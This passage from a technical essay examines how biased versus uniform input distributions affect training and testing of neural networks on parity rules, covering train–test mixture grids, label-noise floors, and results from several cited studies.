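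| Probability of a −1 | Average number of −1s | Threshold five, changed bias | Threshold ten, changed bias | Threshold five, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.024% | under 0.01% | 0.024% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.9% | under 0.01% | 3.1% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 19% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| 0.15 | 7.5 | 39% | 6.0% | 14% |
| 0.20 | 10 | 48% | 21% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The error of the five-minus predictor reaches 25%, half its final value, when q is about 0.11 and an average input has between five and six −1s. With a threshold of ten, the error reaches 25% when q is about 0.21. A tester who did not know the thresholds could therefore estimate them by varying the bias. Mixtures of B and U show how much the failures add to the error, but a tester could not use them to estimate the thresholds. The errors of these two predictors differ by less than 0.03 percentage points on every mixture,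 because almost all the inputs have either very few −1s or about twenty-five.

The location is still somewhat imprecise, because the number of −1s varies at any given bias. At q = 0.1 the average is five, but counts of three and seven are common. For more precision, a tester can fix the count, choose that many positions at random and set those bits to −1. With 1,000 inputs for each count from 0 to 50, this takes at most 51,000 predictions and gives an estimate of every eₘ. The formula then gives the error at any bias, and the straight line gives it on any mixture.

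A tester can run the predictor on every input with three or fewer −1s instead of sampling them. There are only 20,876 such inputs, and together they make up 98.2% of the probability of B, so the tester will know the predictor's error on B to within 1.8 percentage points, with no sampling error.

The curve can also peak in the middle. Suppose a predictor is wrong on every input with 10 to 15 entries equal to −1 and right on all others. Its error is about five in 100 million on B and 0.33% on U, so it is at most 0.33% on every mixture of B and U. But at q = 0.25, an input has an average of 12.5 entries equal to −1, and the error is 67%. A tester who checked only B and U would conclude that the predictor was nearly perfect.

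A single test can cover the whole range by giving every count the same weight. The number of −1s is drawn first, with all values from 0 to d equally likely, and then their positions are drawn. Medvedev and colleagues use such a distribution as half of the training mixture in one of their proofs. The error on it is the unweighted average of the eₘ. This is also the average of error(q) over all q from 0 to 1, since C(d, m) · qᵐ · (1 − q)ᵈ⁻ᵐ has the same average, 1/(d + 1), for every m.

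| Inputs the predictor gets wrong | Error on B | Error on U | Highest error at any bias from B to U | Error with equal weight on every count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half of those with six or more −1s (five-minus) | 0.024% | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| All with five or fewer −1s | 99.95% | 0.0000002% | 99.95% | 12% |
| All with 10 to 15 −1s | 0.000005% | 0.33% | 67% | 12% |

The equal-weight test detects all three predictors, but its result is hard to interpret on its own. It gives the single input with no −1s as much weight as all 126 trillion inputs with exactly twenty-five, so an error of 12% does not mean that the predictor is wrong on 12% of inputs or that a user would see mistakes 12% of the time. The test is most useful for showing that there is a problem, after which the tester can look at the error for each count of −1s.

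### What a uniform test measures and what it misses

The main reason to include U is that the error rate under U is the fraction of all possible inputs that the predictor gets wrong. Ghoukasian and Kratsios call it the truth-table error, after the table that lists a rule's output for every possible input. For 50-bit inputs, a uniform error of 1% means about 11 trillion wrong inputs. U also has no bias for the tester to choose, so the tester cannot favour a predictor by concentrating on the inputs it handles well.

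For small problems, the tester can compute this number exactly by checking every input. There are only 1,048,576 inputs of 20 bits. For 50 bits, checking every input at a million a second would take about 36 years, so the tester has to sample.

A low error on U is also harder to achieve by handling only a few common inputs. *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (2024) notes that when inputs come from a low-entropy distribution, a model can do well on both its training set and its test set without enough data to learn the target properly. Entropy measures how varied a distribution's draws are. B has an entropy of about 7.1 bits, the same as an even choice among 135 inputs, while U has 50 bits, so a predictor needs to handle far less variety to do well on B.

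But when every input has equal weight, any small group of inputs has very little, however often it occurs in use. For example, the predictor that is wrong on every input with at most five −1s fails on almost every input from B, but a test on ten million uniform inputs would have a 98% chance of finding none of its mistakes.

Models trained on uniform inputs can have related weaknesses. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on uniform sequences of numbers, with tasks such as keeping a running total modulo n (parity when n = 2). The models first learned to write out every intermediate total, and further training removed these steps one by one. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the models on sequences whose overall sum was biased, and in two examples with 25 steps, accuracy fell as the models wrote out less. The researchers suggest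 that the models had learned shortcuts, which can generalise worse than working through the steps. A developer who tested only on uniform sequences could easily have missed the decline.

The inputs that a uniform test rarely samples can even be the most informative ones. In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) starts with a family of rules on n bits, each identified by an n-bit index, and changes every rule on just n inputs so that its labels there spell out the index. Those n labels are enough to identify the whole rule, but a uniform draw lands on one of the n inputs with probability n/2ⁿ. For n = 50, telling a changed rule from the original with 75% reliability would take at least 11 trillion uniform examples. A predictor that follows the original rule would therefore pass any uniform test of practical size, even if it were wrong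 on most of the 50 changed inputs. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the construction depends on some examples being far more informative than others, and leaves open whether more natural tasks have this property.

Other errors remain small at both ends and at every bias between them. Suppose a predictor is wrong only when ten particular relevant bits are all −1. Its error is q¹⁰, which is just under 0.1% on U and lower at every smaller q. But in the non-uniform part of the distribution that Yin and colleagues use, the relevant bits are all −1 half the time, so the predictor is wrong at least half the time. Changing a bias that all the bits share does little to reveal errors that depend on particular combinations of bits. To find them, a tester needs some idea of which combinations are likely to occur in use.

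At a minimum, a tester should report the error on B and the error on U separately. Either can be close to zero while the other is 50% or more, and an average of the two doesn't show which is high. Readers can also use the two figures to calculate the error on any mixture of B and U. Medvedev and colleagues report both the error at μ = 0.96 and the uniform error for each trained network. The tester should also report the number of test inputs. Finding no mistakes in 8,192 inputs shows with 95% confidence only that the error is below about 0.037%. The five-minus predictor's error on B is lower than that, so a test of this size could miss it.

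## Choosing the training distributions

Unlike the test weight λ, the training weight α affects which predictor training produces. To compare training distributions fairly, a tester has to score the resulting predictors on the same inputs, and the uniform error is a natural score. For parity, adding inputs that the test almost never uses can make training succeed where uniform inputs alone fail, so training on uniform inputs does not always give the lowest uniform error.

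### Three training distributions for one rule

The failed run on uniform inputs described earlier, with 25 relevant bits out of 50, was part of a larger experiment in which Medvedev and colleagues also trained networks on B alone and on a half-and-half mixture (α = 0.5). They measured each network's error on both B and U. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units and started from PyTorch's default random weights. They trained both layers together using SGD on the square loss, (output − label)², with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 64 fresh examples. Training stopped after a million steps, or earlier if the loss fell below 0.01. They ran each experiment five times, tested on 8,192 inputs and plotted the mean and standard deviation.

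Only the networks trained on the mixture learned a function that also worked on U. Networks trained on B alone or U alone did not, even though the U-only batches had twice as many uniform examples as the mixture batches.

The mixture also had a clear advantage over U when 2% or 5% of the training labels were wrong. This matters because Gaussian elimination can't cope with wrong labels. (The early stopping rule can only have affected the noiseless runs. With 2% label noise, even a perfect predictor has an average square loss of about 0.08.)

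Medvedev and colleagues did little tuning, but they tried other batch sizes and learning rates and saw no important difference. In another experiment, with 5 relevant bits out of 50 and a deeper network, learning was again much faster on the mixture than on U. They tried only three values of α for the 25-bit parity, so their results do not show that one half is the best share.

### How biased inputs expose the relevant bits

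The explanation starts with the average of the label multiplied by a single bit. If the bit is relevant, it appears twice in this product and cancels, because its square is 1. That leaves the other k − 1 relevant bits. If the bit is irrelevant, the product contains k + 1 different bits. Under B the bits are independent with mean μ, so

average of label × relevant bit = μᵏ⁻¹
average of label × irrelevant bit = μᵏ⁺¹

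In the running example, these averages are about 0.375 for the relevant bits and 0.346 for the others. Both are large because most bits and most labels from B are +1. The average is higher for the relevant bits because only a −1 in a relevant position flips the label. Under U both averages are zero.

The gap between the two averages is μᵏ⁻¹(1 − μ²), and it depends strongly on the bias. For k = 25:

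| Probability of a +1 | Mean μ | Relevant bit | Irrelevant bit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000004 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0047 | 0.0030 | 0.0017 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.015 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.375 | 0.346 | 0.029 |
| 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.786 | 0.770 | 0.016 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.949 | 0.004 |

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gap is largest when μ² = (k − 1)/(k + 1), which gives μ = 0.961 for k = 25. The bias in the experiment is almost exactly the one that best separates the two kinds of bit. As a rule of thumb, the best p is about 1 − 1/(2k). With a weaker bias, the product of 24 averages is close to zero, while with a much stronger one, nearly every input is all +1s and gives no information about any bit.

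Cornacchia and Mossel trained networks on the parity of 10 bits out of 100, first on biased inputs and then on uniform ones. Training was fastest when p was close to 0 or 1, but it took more than 100,000 steps when p was near one half or as extreme as 0.001 or 0.999. The formula fits this pattern. For k = 10, the gap is 0.074 at p = 0.95, but only 0.004 at p = 0.999 and about one in a billion at p = 0.55.

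These averages largely determine a network's first gradients. While the output is still close to zero, the gradient for the weight between bit i and a hidden unit is proportional to the average of label × bit i over the inputs that activate the unit. The weights on relevant bits therefore tend to grow slightly faster.

A single batch is too small to show the difference reliably. In 64 inputs from B, each of these averages typically differs from its true value by about 0.12, or four times the gap. Much of that error is common to all the bits, because most of them equal +1 in any given input, so it cancels when a relevant bit is compared with an irrelevant one. With about 720 examples from B, the difference between the two is twice its standard error. The half-and-half mixture needs about 20,000 examples to reach the same ratio, because its uniform inputs halve the gap and add noise. That is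 about 310 batches, a tiny part of a million steps.

### Why a network also needs uniform inputs

Medvedev and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm can learn any parity from a half-and-half mixture, even with noisy labels. In the biased half, each bit is +1 with probability 1 − 1/d, which for 50 bits is exactly the B of the running example. The algorithm works as follows:

- For each bit, estimate the average of the label multiplied by that bit.
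- Find the midpoint between the largest and smallest estimates.
- Take the bits above the midpoint as the set S, and output their parity.

The number of examples needed grows roughly as d² log d. If a share η of the labels is wrong, every correlation shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η, so 5% noise raises the requirement by about 23%. Since the algorithm recovers the exact rule, its output is right under every test distribution. (As written, the procedure fails if all the bits are relevant, because it then divides them according to chance errors in the estimates.)

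The uniform half only weakens the correlations, so the same algorithm would need fewer examples from B alone. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why networks trained on B alone fail on U. The algorithm doesn't need uniform inputs because its output is always a parity, while an ordinary network could just as well learn something like a Hamming mixture.

To see what uniform inputs add, suppose a network's hidden units already respond only to the 25 relevant bits and weight them equally. The units then encode how many of these bits are −1. The label alternates as this count rises, and the network still needs examples at each count to learn that pattern.

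| −1s among the 25 relevant bits | Label | Share of inputs from B | Share of inputs from U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 60.3% | 0.000003% |
| 1 | −1 | 30.8% | 0.00007% |
| 2 | +1 | 7.5% | 0.0009% |
| 3 | −1 | 1.2% | 0.007% |
| 4 | +1 | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| 5 to 20 | Alternates | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 21 to 25 | Alternates | Almost none | 0.05% |

A network trained on B gets many examples with up to three −1s but very few with the counts that make up nearly all of U. Training on U provides those counts, but no correlation to make the hidden units favour the relevant bits. The mixture provides both the counts and the correlation. Even a count of four, which is rare in both B and U, occurs more than 50,000 times in 64 million mixed examples.

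Medvedev and colleagues prove this two-step account for a simplified version of SGD. The network has 4d + 6 hidden units (206 for 50 bits), and its first-layer weights start at zero. SGD first adjusts only this layer, with a penalty that subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each gradient and sets gradients smaller than that amount to zero. On inputs from B, subtracting 0.36 would leave about 0.015 for every relevant bit and nothing for the others. SGD then trains only the second layer. The proof replaces U with the equal-weight distribution described earlier, so that no count among the relevant bits is too rare.

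The conditions in the proof differ greatly from those in the experiment. The proof's bound on examples and steps grows as d⁹, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ for 50 bits even before the other factors. The size of the penalty also depends on k, so setting it requires knowing how many bits are relevant, though not which ones. The experiment used ordinary SGD on both layers, and the published plots show errors rather than weights. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the ordinary network also finds the relevant bits first and the alternating pattern second.

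### Related studies and what they tested on

Other researchers have used non-uniform inputs to make parities learnable, but they did not all test on the same inputs, so their results can look more alike than they are. The main papers are *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020); Malach and others (2021); Cornacchia and Mossel; and *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023).

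| Study | Training inputs | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Malach | Half from U, half with all relevant bits equal | Same as training |
| Malach and others | Mixture of U and biased inputs | Same as training |
| Cornacchia and Mossel | Biased inputs first, then U | U |
| Abbe and colleagues | Mixture of U and biased inputs, shuffled or with the biased ones first | Same mixture |
| Medvedev and colleagues | U, B, or half of each | U and B |

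The error measured on the training mixture still bounds the error on uniform inputs. In Daniely and Malach's setting, where α is 0.5, the error on uniform inputs is at most twice the error they bound.

The non-uniform half of Daniely and Malach's inputs is unusually helpful. In each of these inputs, the relevant bits are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the irrelevant bits are uniform. Because k is odd, each relevant bit equals the label. Over the whole mixture, label × bit averages 0.5 for a relevant bit and zero for an irrelevant one, compared with 0.188 and 0.173 for a half-and-half mixture of B and U. With an even k, as in Yin and colleagues' similar mixture, no single bit of the non-uniform inputs is correlated with the label.

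Only someone who already knows S can generate these inputs, and the inputs reveal S even without labels, because any two relevant bits agree three quarters of the time and all other pairs agree half the time. This does not matter for Daniely and Malach's main aim, which was to show that gradient training on a network can succeed where no linear method of reasonable size can. Their theorem also requires k to be at most about the tenth root of the number of input bits, so 25 relevant bits would require about 10¹⁴ input bits, ignoring constants. In a separate experiment, they trained a network to decide whether the sum of three handwritten digits was even. It reached almost 80% accuracy while linear models barely beat chance, but this experiment did not use the special inputs, so it provides little evidence about the benefit of changing the distribution.

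Medvedev and colleagues prove that a suitable training distribution makes any rule learnable if a circuit of modest size can compute it. In their proof, the distribution leaks the rule. They write the rule as a string of bits and give each bit its own input, which appears slightly more often if the bit is 1 than if it is 0. A learner can recover the rule by counting these inputs, without using the labels. They call this a form of "cheating" and define a stricter setting, in which the training distribution may depend on the class of rules and on the test distribution, but not on the particular rule. B and U satisfy this condition. An experimenter can ensure this by fixing the training distributions before choosing S at random.

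They also relate choosing a training distribution to letting the learner submit a list of inputs in advance and receive their labels. The two are nearly equivalent if the training distribution may itself be chosen at random, because sampling repeatedly from the list soon produces every input on it. For parity, a good list would be the 50 inputs with a single −1, which are also common in B.

Malach and others trained and tested on the same mixture of biased and uniform inputs. According to Medvedev and colleagues, those experiments showed that this made noiseless parities of about log d of the d input bits learnable, or roughly four to six bits when d is 50. The accompanying theory covers a linear predictor attached to a ready-made parity module. The parity assumption is built into this model, so the theory doesn't show that an ordinary network would find the same rule.

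### Whether the order of the examples matters

Cornacchia and Mossel train first on biased inputs and then on uniform ones. On the parity of 20 bits out of 100, their network of 100 hidden units still had an error of one half on uniform inputs after the biased training. When the training inputs became uniform, that error quickly fell to zero. The whole run took 16,000 epochs (an epoch is usually one pass through a training set). A network trained on uniform inputs from the start had made no progress after 25,000 epochs. When the bias changed gradually instead, the error on uniform inputs fell slowly to zero, without the long flat stretch at one half.

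They also prove that a two-stage method can learn any parity with an even number of relevant bits, using a number of computations that grows roughly as d³k⁸. The method requires an unusual loss function and convenient starting weights, but its computation grows far more slowly than that of gradient methods of limited precision on uniform inputs, which need d raised to a power proportional to k.

Medvedev and colleagues argue that the overall training distribution matters, not the order. Abbe and colleagues provide a more direct comparison because they change only the order of the training data. Their main task was the parity of 5 bits out of 100, with μ = 0.98 for the biased inputs. They varied the share of biased inputs from 0.01% to 50% and trained a network with four hidden layers, using ten seeds. In ordinary training, each batch came from the whole dataset. In biased-first training,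 the network started with only the inputs that had at most 25 −1s, which were almost exactly the biased ones, and then trained on the whole dataset.

Starting with the biased inputs reduced the number of examples needed, most of all when the biased share was 1%. In separate runs with fresh examples, biased-first training took about the same number of steps at every share, while ordinary training took longer as biased inputs became rarer. When the share was 50%, starting with the biased inputs was harmful.

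The correlations help explain this. On the biased inputs, the average of label × bit is about 0.922 for a relevant bit and 0.886 for an irrelevant one, a gap of 0.037. In a mixture with 1% biased inputs, the gap shrinks to about 0.0004, and about half of all batches of 64 contain no biased inputs. Putting the biased inputs first restores the full gap at the start of training. In a half-and-half mixture, every batch contains plenty of them. So Medvedev and colleagues are probably right that order is unimportant for the mixture they used, but it matters a lot when biased inputs are scarce.

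The paper's formal separation covers a more extreme case, in which the biased share is below about d⁻⁴. Biased-first training then takes a number of steps roughly proportional to d, while ordinary training of a similar-sized network with noisy gradients needs at least on the order of d². For 100 bits, d⁻⁴ is one in a hundred million, and the lower bound assumes batches of around 10¹⁶ examples, so the experiments are better evidence for realistic sizes.

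The benefit is also smaller for some other rules. Abbe and colleagues tried a target equal to the parity of five bits plus half the parity of six other bits. Starting with biased inputs helped the network learn the five-bit parity but not the six-bit one.

### Rules that need more than one bias

Giving every bit the same bias works for parity, but it can hide relevant bits in other rules. Consider this rule on four bits:

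label = x₂x₄ if x₂ = x₃
label = x₁x₂ if x₂ ≠ x₃

Flipping the first bit changes the label whenever the second and third bits differ. But suppose all four bits are independent with the same mean μ. The average label is then μ², and the average of the label times the first bit is μ³. For every μ, the latter would be the same if the first bit were unrelated to the label, so it does not reveal the bit's effect. The same is true of the third bit.

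Medvedev and colleagues overlook such cases in one of their proofs, which concerns rules that depend on any k of the d bits and uses a mixture of k different biases, each shared by all the bits. They state that the corrected correlation of a relevant bit can't be zero for every μ. In this example it is, so the proof doesn't work for every rule that the theorem is meant to cover.

Giving each bit its own bias solves the problem. If the bits have means μ₁ to μ₄, the covariance between the label and the first bit is (1 − μ₁²)(μ₂ − μ₃)/2, which is zero only if the second and third bits have equal means or the first bit never varies. Elsewhere in the paper, Medvedev and colleagues draw each bit's mean separately at random between −1 and 1 and mix the resulting inputs half and half with U. A network learned a rule that depended on 9 of 50 bits much faster from such a mixture than from uniform inputs.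 Random biases are therefore safer than a shared one when the rule is unfamiliar.

### Why matching the test distribution is not always best

Matching the training distribution to the test distribution seems the obvious default, but it can be inefficient even when learning is easy. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, give the example of a student with 100 hours to prepare for an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. Suppose the error rate on each topic is one divided by the number of hours spent on it. If the student spends a share q of the time on European history, the expected error is

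error = 0.9/(100q) + 0.1/(100(1 − q))

If the student divides the time 90 to 10 between European and Chinese history, like the exam, the error is 2.00%. One more hour of Chinese history would then reduce the error about nine times as much as one more hour of European history, because the student has spent so little time on Chinese history. The best division is 75 to 25, with an error of 1.60%.

More generally, if error falls as 1/nᵃ after n hours and the topics are equally difficult, the best share of study time for each topic is proportional to its share of the exam raised to the power 1/(a + 1). When a is one half, European history should get about 81% of the time, and error falls by much less, from 12.65% to 12.29%. Medvedev and colleagues argue that for mixtures like this, the best training proportions almost always differ from the test proportions.

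This example does not explain the parity results, because it assumes that studying one topic does not help with the other. If B and U were separate topics and the test used only U, the formula would give no training time to B. But training only on U failed in the 25-bit experiment, where the biased inputs help because they make it easier to learn from the uniform ones.

Pérez-Guijarro proves a stronger result that holds for every efficient learning algorithm, not only gradient training. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. One can use these functions to construct rules whose labels look random to any efficient learner that doesn't know a secret index. Uniform examples are then almost useless to such a learner, even when it will be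 tested only on uniform inputs.

As described earlier, Pérez-Guijarro changes each rule on n special inputs so that their labels encode the index. With n = 50, a learner trained only on these inputs would see all of them after about 225 examples on average, and could then work out the rest of the rule. So if one-way functions exist, training on a different distribution can be far better than training on the test distribution. Pérez-Guijarro admits that the construction is artificial, because the labels of a few known inputs were chosen to reveal the answer. Parity is a more natural example, but the advantage there is proven only for restricted methods such as gradient training.

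### Finding the cause of a high uniform error

In the running example, a network can have a uniform error near 50% for two different reasons. If it is trained on U alone, the data determine the rule, but training does not find the rule. A network trained on B alone may fit B almost perfectly, but the data do not determine its answers on typical uniform inputs.

The in-distribution error distinguishes these cases. If it is also close to that of guessing, training has not found a rule that works even on its own inputs, and the tester should suspect the optimisation before the data. If it is low but the uniform error is high, the network has learned something that works only on the training distribution. When training reuses a fixed set of examples, the tester should also check the error on those examples. A network that gets them right but fails on fresh inputs from the same distribution has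 memorised them or has had too little data. By contrast, Paren's transformer at 18 bits needed more steps to fit even its training set.

An experimenter can confirm an optimisation failure by showing that a different method succeeds on the same kind of data. For noiseless parity, Gaussian elimination is an easy check. Training for longer or from different starting weights can also confirm this, but only if the new run succeeds, because after another failure the cause would still be unknown.

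Cornacchia and Mossel's two-stage experiment is particularly good evidence. In the second stage, the network trained only on uniform inputs and reached zero error on them, whereas the network that started on uniform inputs with random weights made no progress. The uniform inputs were informative enough in both cases, and the difference was in the network's weights when training on them began. A developer who had seen only the failed run might have blamed the uniform data.

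## Filling in the grid of training and test mixtures

Each trained network fills one row of a train–test grid. A tester needs several rows to learn how the training inputs affect the result. The differences between those rows have to come from the mixture weight used in training rather than from tuning, chance or unequal training time.

### The procedure

1. Choose the training weights before training anything. Include α = 0, α = 1 and at least one value in between.
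2. Give every run the same network, batch size and number of steps.
3. Train several seeds at each weight.
4. Freeze each predictor: save its weights, stop all updates and switch off any random or batch-dependent parts.
5. Test every predictor on fresh inputs from B and, separately, on fresh inputs from U. Use the same test inputs for all of them, so that an unusually hard sample affects every row.
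6. Calculate the columns in between as weighted averages of these two errors.
7. Report both errors for every seed.

A tester cannot calculate the middle rows in the same way. In the parity experiment of Medvedev and colleagues, a tester could not have predicted from the failures with B alone and U alone that the half-and-half mixture would succeed.

Training times can become unequal by accident, for example through an early stopping rule like the one in that experiment. About 97% of batches of 64 inputs from B contain no input with more than five −1s, so a rule that uses the loss on a single batch can end training on B as soon as the network does well on the common inputs, even if more steps would have improved it on the rest. Training for a fixed number of steps avoids this problem.

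The step at which the tester freezes the network also matters. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studied language models that could learn either of two grammatical rules. Training loss and in-distribution accuracy were stable and similar for all seeds, but for some seeds, accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs kept swinging between checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps. The researchers attribute this to competition between the two rules. If a tester freezes such a network at the planned last step, its uniform error depends partly on where in the swing that step falls. Measuring the error at several late checkpoints as well shows whether it has settled.

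### An invented grid

Suppose a tester trains one predictor at each of three training weights and gets the errors below. The numbers are invented. The tester measures only the columns for λ = 0 and λ = 1 and calculates the three between them using the weighted average.

| Training weight α | λ = 0 (B) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 (U) | In-distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
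| 0 | 0.02% | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 3% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The predictor trained on B alone has the lowest in-distribution error, a hundredth of the next lowest, but it does no better than chance on uniform inputs. Ranking the predictors by in-distribution error is misleading because each of the three is tested on a different distribution, and low error is easiest to achieve on B without learning the true rule.

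Each column gives every predictor the same test. The predictor trained on the mixture does best in every column except the first. The two lines, 0.02 + 49.98λ and 1 + 2λ, cross at λ of about 0.02, so the predictor trained on B is better only below that value, when fewer than about one test input in 49 is uniform. It is therefore the right choice for a product that will receive only inputs from B.

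Such reversals also occur outside invented examples, though they may be uncommon. Earlier studies of image and language models had found that models with better in-distribution performance usually did better on shifted data too, and almost never did worse. Teney, Lin and colleagues reported in 2023 that inverse correlations occur on several real-world datasets. In-distribution accuracy is therefore a reasonable first guess at how a model will do on other data, but it can't replace testing the model on that data.

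### Choosing settings without looking at the test cells

Every row depends on choices such as the learning rate and network size. If a tester tries many settings and keeps the one with the lowest error in the grid, that error is too low on average, because the choice favours lucky results. For example, suppose 20 settings all produce predictors that guess on U. On 8,192 uniform inputs, each measured error typically differs from 50% by about 0.55 percentage points, so the lowest of the 20 will be around 49%. That looks like slight learning, but the same predictor's error on fresh inputs will be about 50%.

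*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) raises the same concern about the field of domain generalisation, where researchers train models on several kinds of data and test them on a kind that should be new to them. According to the paper, the field's standard protocol still risks leaking information about the test data.

The simplest safeguard is to choose settings with a separate validation set and draw the test inputs afterwards. The tester still has to decide where the validation inputs come from. If they come from the row's own training mixture, the grid shows what a developer would get without access to other inputs. The validation set for α = 0 then contains only inputs from B, so the tester cannot use it to distinguish a setting that leads to the true rule from one that leads to something like the five-minus predictor. If the validation inputs are uniform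 in every row, the grid shows the best result possible from each training distribution when someone with uniform labelled inputs picks the settings. Both approaches are useful, but a tester should not mix them in one grid. Every row should also get the same number of attempts, since a row with 50 attempts has more chances of a lucky result than a row with five.

### Label noise sets a floor

If a share η of the test labels is wrong, rearranging the earlier correction for label noise gives the measured error of a predictor with true error e:

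η + (1 − 2η) · e

The lowest value is η, which Medvedev and colleagues mark with dotted lines in their plots. With 5% noise, the invented errors of 0.02%, 1%, 3% and 50% would become about 5.02%, 5.9%, 7.7% and 50%. All the differences shrink by a tenth, but the small errors become the hardest to detect because chance variation around 5% hides them. A tester would need roughly six million inputs to tell 5.02% from 5% with reasonable confidence.

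With parity, an experimenter can avoid this by testing on clean labels. When people supply the labels, the experimenter should estimate the noise rate and print the resulting error floor beside the grid. Otherwise, readers may take a 5% error caused by label noise as a sign that the predictor failed to learn part of the rule.

### A parity study with intermediate steps

Yin and colleagues filled in most of one column of such a grid for a model that writes out intermediate results before it answers. They used a design from Kim and Suzuki's *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2025), which splits a parity into products of two values. With 64 relevant bits, the first 32 steps each multiply a pair of bits, the next 16 multiply pairs of those results, and so on until step 63 gives the answer. During training, the model receives the correct result of every step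 as well as the final label.

The model is a single-layer transformer. At each step it takes a weighted average of the earlier values and applies a fixed function that turns an average of 0 into −1 and an average of +1 or −1 into +1. If the model puts half the weight on each of two bits, their average is +1 or −1 when they agree and 0 when they differ, so the output is their product. The model only has to learn which two values to multiply at each step.

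Yin and colleagues trained on the mixture described earlier, in which a share ρ of the inputs is uniform and the rest have all their relevant bits equal, so ρ corresponds to the training weight α. They also poisoned the training data by flipping the signs of some intermediate results. They tried seven patterns of poisoning at each of five values of ρ (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), for 35 cases in total. Each input had 128 bits, 64 of them relevant, and training lasted 5,000 epochs. All the test inputs were uniform.

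The test loss rose as ρ fell. Training on uniform inputs gave a lower loss than any case with a smaller ρ, except when 40% of the results of the first two steps had the wrong sign. Yin and colleagues ran the experiments five times, plotted the mean and variance of the test loss for each case, and described the results as stable. They computed the variance by dividing by five instead of the usual four, which makes it a fifth lower. They reported the loss but not the error rate.

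### Why the non-uniform inputs hurt

Their explanation starts from the first gradient. To find the two bits that belong to a step, training relies on the average of the step's correct result multiplied by two candidate bits. For the right pair this product is always 1, because the result is itself the product of those bits. For a wrong pair of relevant bits, it averages zero on uniform inputs but equals 1 whenever all the relevant bits are equal. Over the whole training mixture:

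average for the right pair = 1
average for a wrong pair of relevant bits = 1 − ρ

The gap is ρ, so it vanishes at ρ = 0, where Yin and colleagues prove that training always fails. For example, to learn a parity of four bits, the model should compute x₁x₂ in the first step and x₃x₄ in the second. When all four bits are equal, x₁x₃ fits the first step equally well, because every such product is +1. A model that learned x₁x₃ and x₃x₄ would output x₁x₃x₃x₄ = x₁x₄, which is wrong on half of all uniform inputs. Every intermediate result and every label at ρ = 0 is +1, so a model that always outputs +1 also fits the data perfectly. No training method could recover the rule from these labels without some further assumption, such as that the relevant bits are the ones that always agree.

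When ρ is above zero, the data determine the rule, but the signal is weaker. Flipping a fraction q of the results of one first-level step multiplies the gap by 1 − 2q, giving ρ(1 − 2q). This fits the exception in the experiment. Uniform inputs with 40% of the results flipped leave a gap of 0.2, slightly less than the 0.25 that clean data give at ρ = 0.25.

At q = 0.5 the signal is gone. With 63 steps, half the results of one step make up only 1/126 of all the intermediate results, and Yin and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates very little poisoning. This is the worst case, in which every flip hits the same step. The same number of flips spread evenly over all the steps would affect under 1% of each step's results and do almost no harm.

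For later steps, it also matters which examples the flips fall on. A later step multiplies two earlier results, so flips in any two of the three values (the two earlier results and the later one) cancel. If each value is flipped on the same quarter of the examples, the product of all three has the wrong sign on 25% of examples. If each is flipped on a different quarter, it has the wrong sign on 75%, and the signal points the wrong way. In the experiment, poisoning a quarter of the results at steps 33, 34 and 49 gave a clearly higher loss than two other patterns at the same steps.

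The theorem behind this account gives a necessary and sufficient condition for success, but only for very large inputs and a single large gradient step. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the number of bits required is astronomical. Under the theory, 40% poisoning should make no difference, but in the 128-bit experiment it raised the loss considerably.

They conclude that a shift away from uniform training inputs always hurts this method. This is compatible with the experiments in which biased inputs made a 25-bit parity learnable, because the two tasks are hard for different reasons. A network that sees only inputs and final labels gets almost no signal from uniform inputs, so biased inputs help by providing one. A model that also receives the intermediate results already has a strong signal on uniform inputs, because each step involves just two values. For that model, inputs with all the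 relevant bits equal only make it harder to tell which pairs belong together.

Yin and colleagues also claim that writing out steps makes performance worse than answering directly, but their evidence for this is weaker. They prove that a one-layer transformer can learn to answer directly when ρ is not close to 0 or 1. However, they give the model a cosine function that converts the average of the relevant bits into their parity, and setting its frequency requires knowing k. The model therefore only has to find the relevant bits. All 35 experimental cases use intermediate steps, so they do not test the comparison.

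### Whether five test distributions are necessary

In an appendix, Yin and colleagues argue that a well-trained predictor should identify the relevant bits whatever inputs it was trained on, and that testing it at all five values of ρ is "the only fair measure" of its performance. Their wording is ambiguous, because they say in the same paragraph that the test inputs are uniform.

They may mean that a tester should train at all five values of ρ and test each predictor on uniform inputs, as they did. This design is sound because the loss does not have to change linearly with the training weight, so each value needs its own run.

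If they mean that a tester should run each predictor on inputs generated with all five values of ρ, the claim is wrong. A fixed predictor's error is linear in ρ because ρ is a share in a mixture, so tests at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 determine the error at the other three values. We can see that ρ is a share from their program, which generates n uniform inputs and then overwrites the relevant bits in (1 − ρ)n of them.

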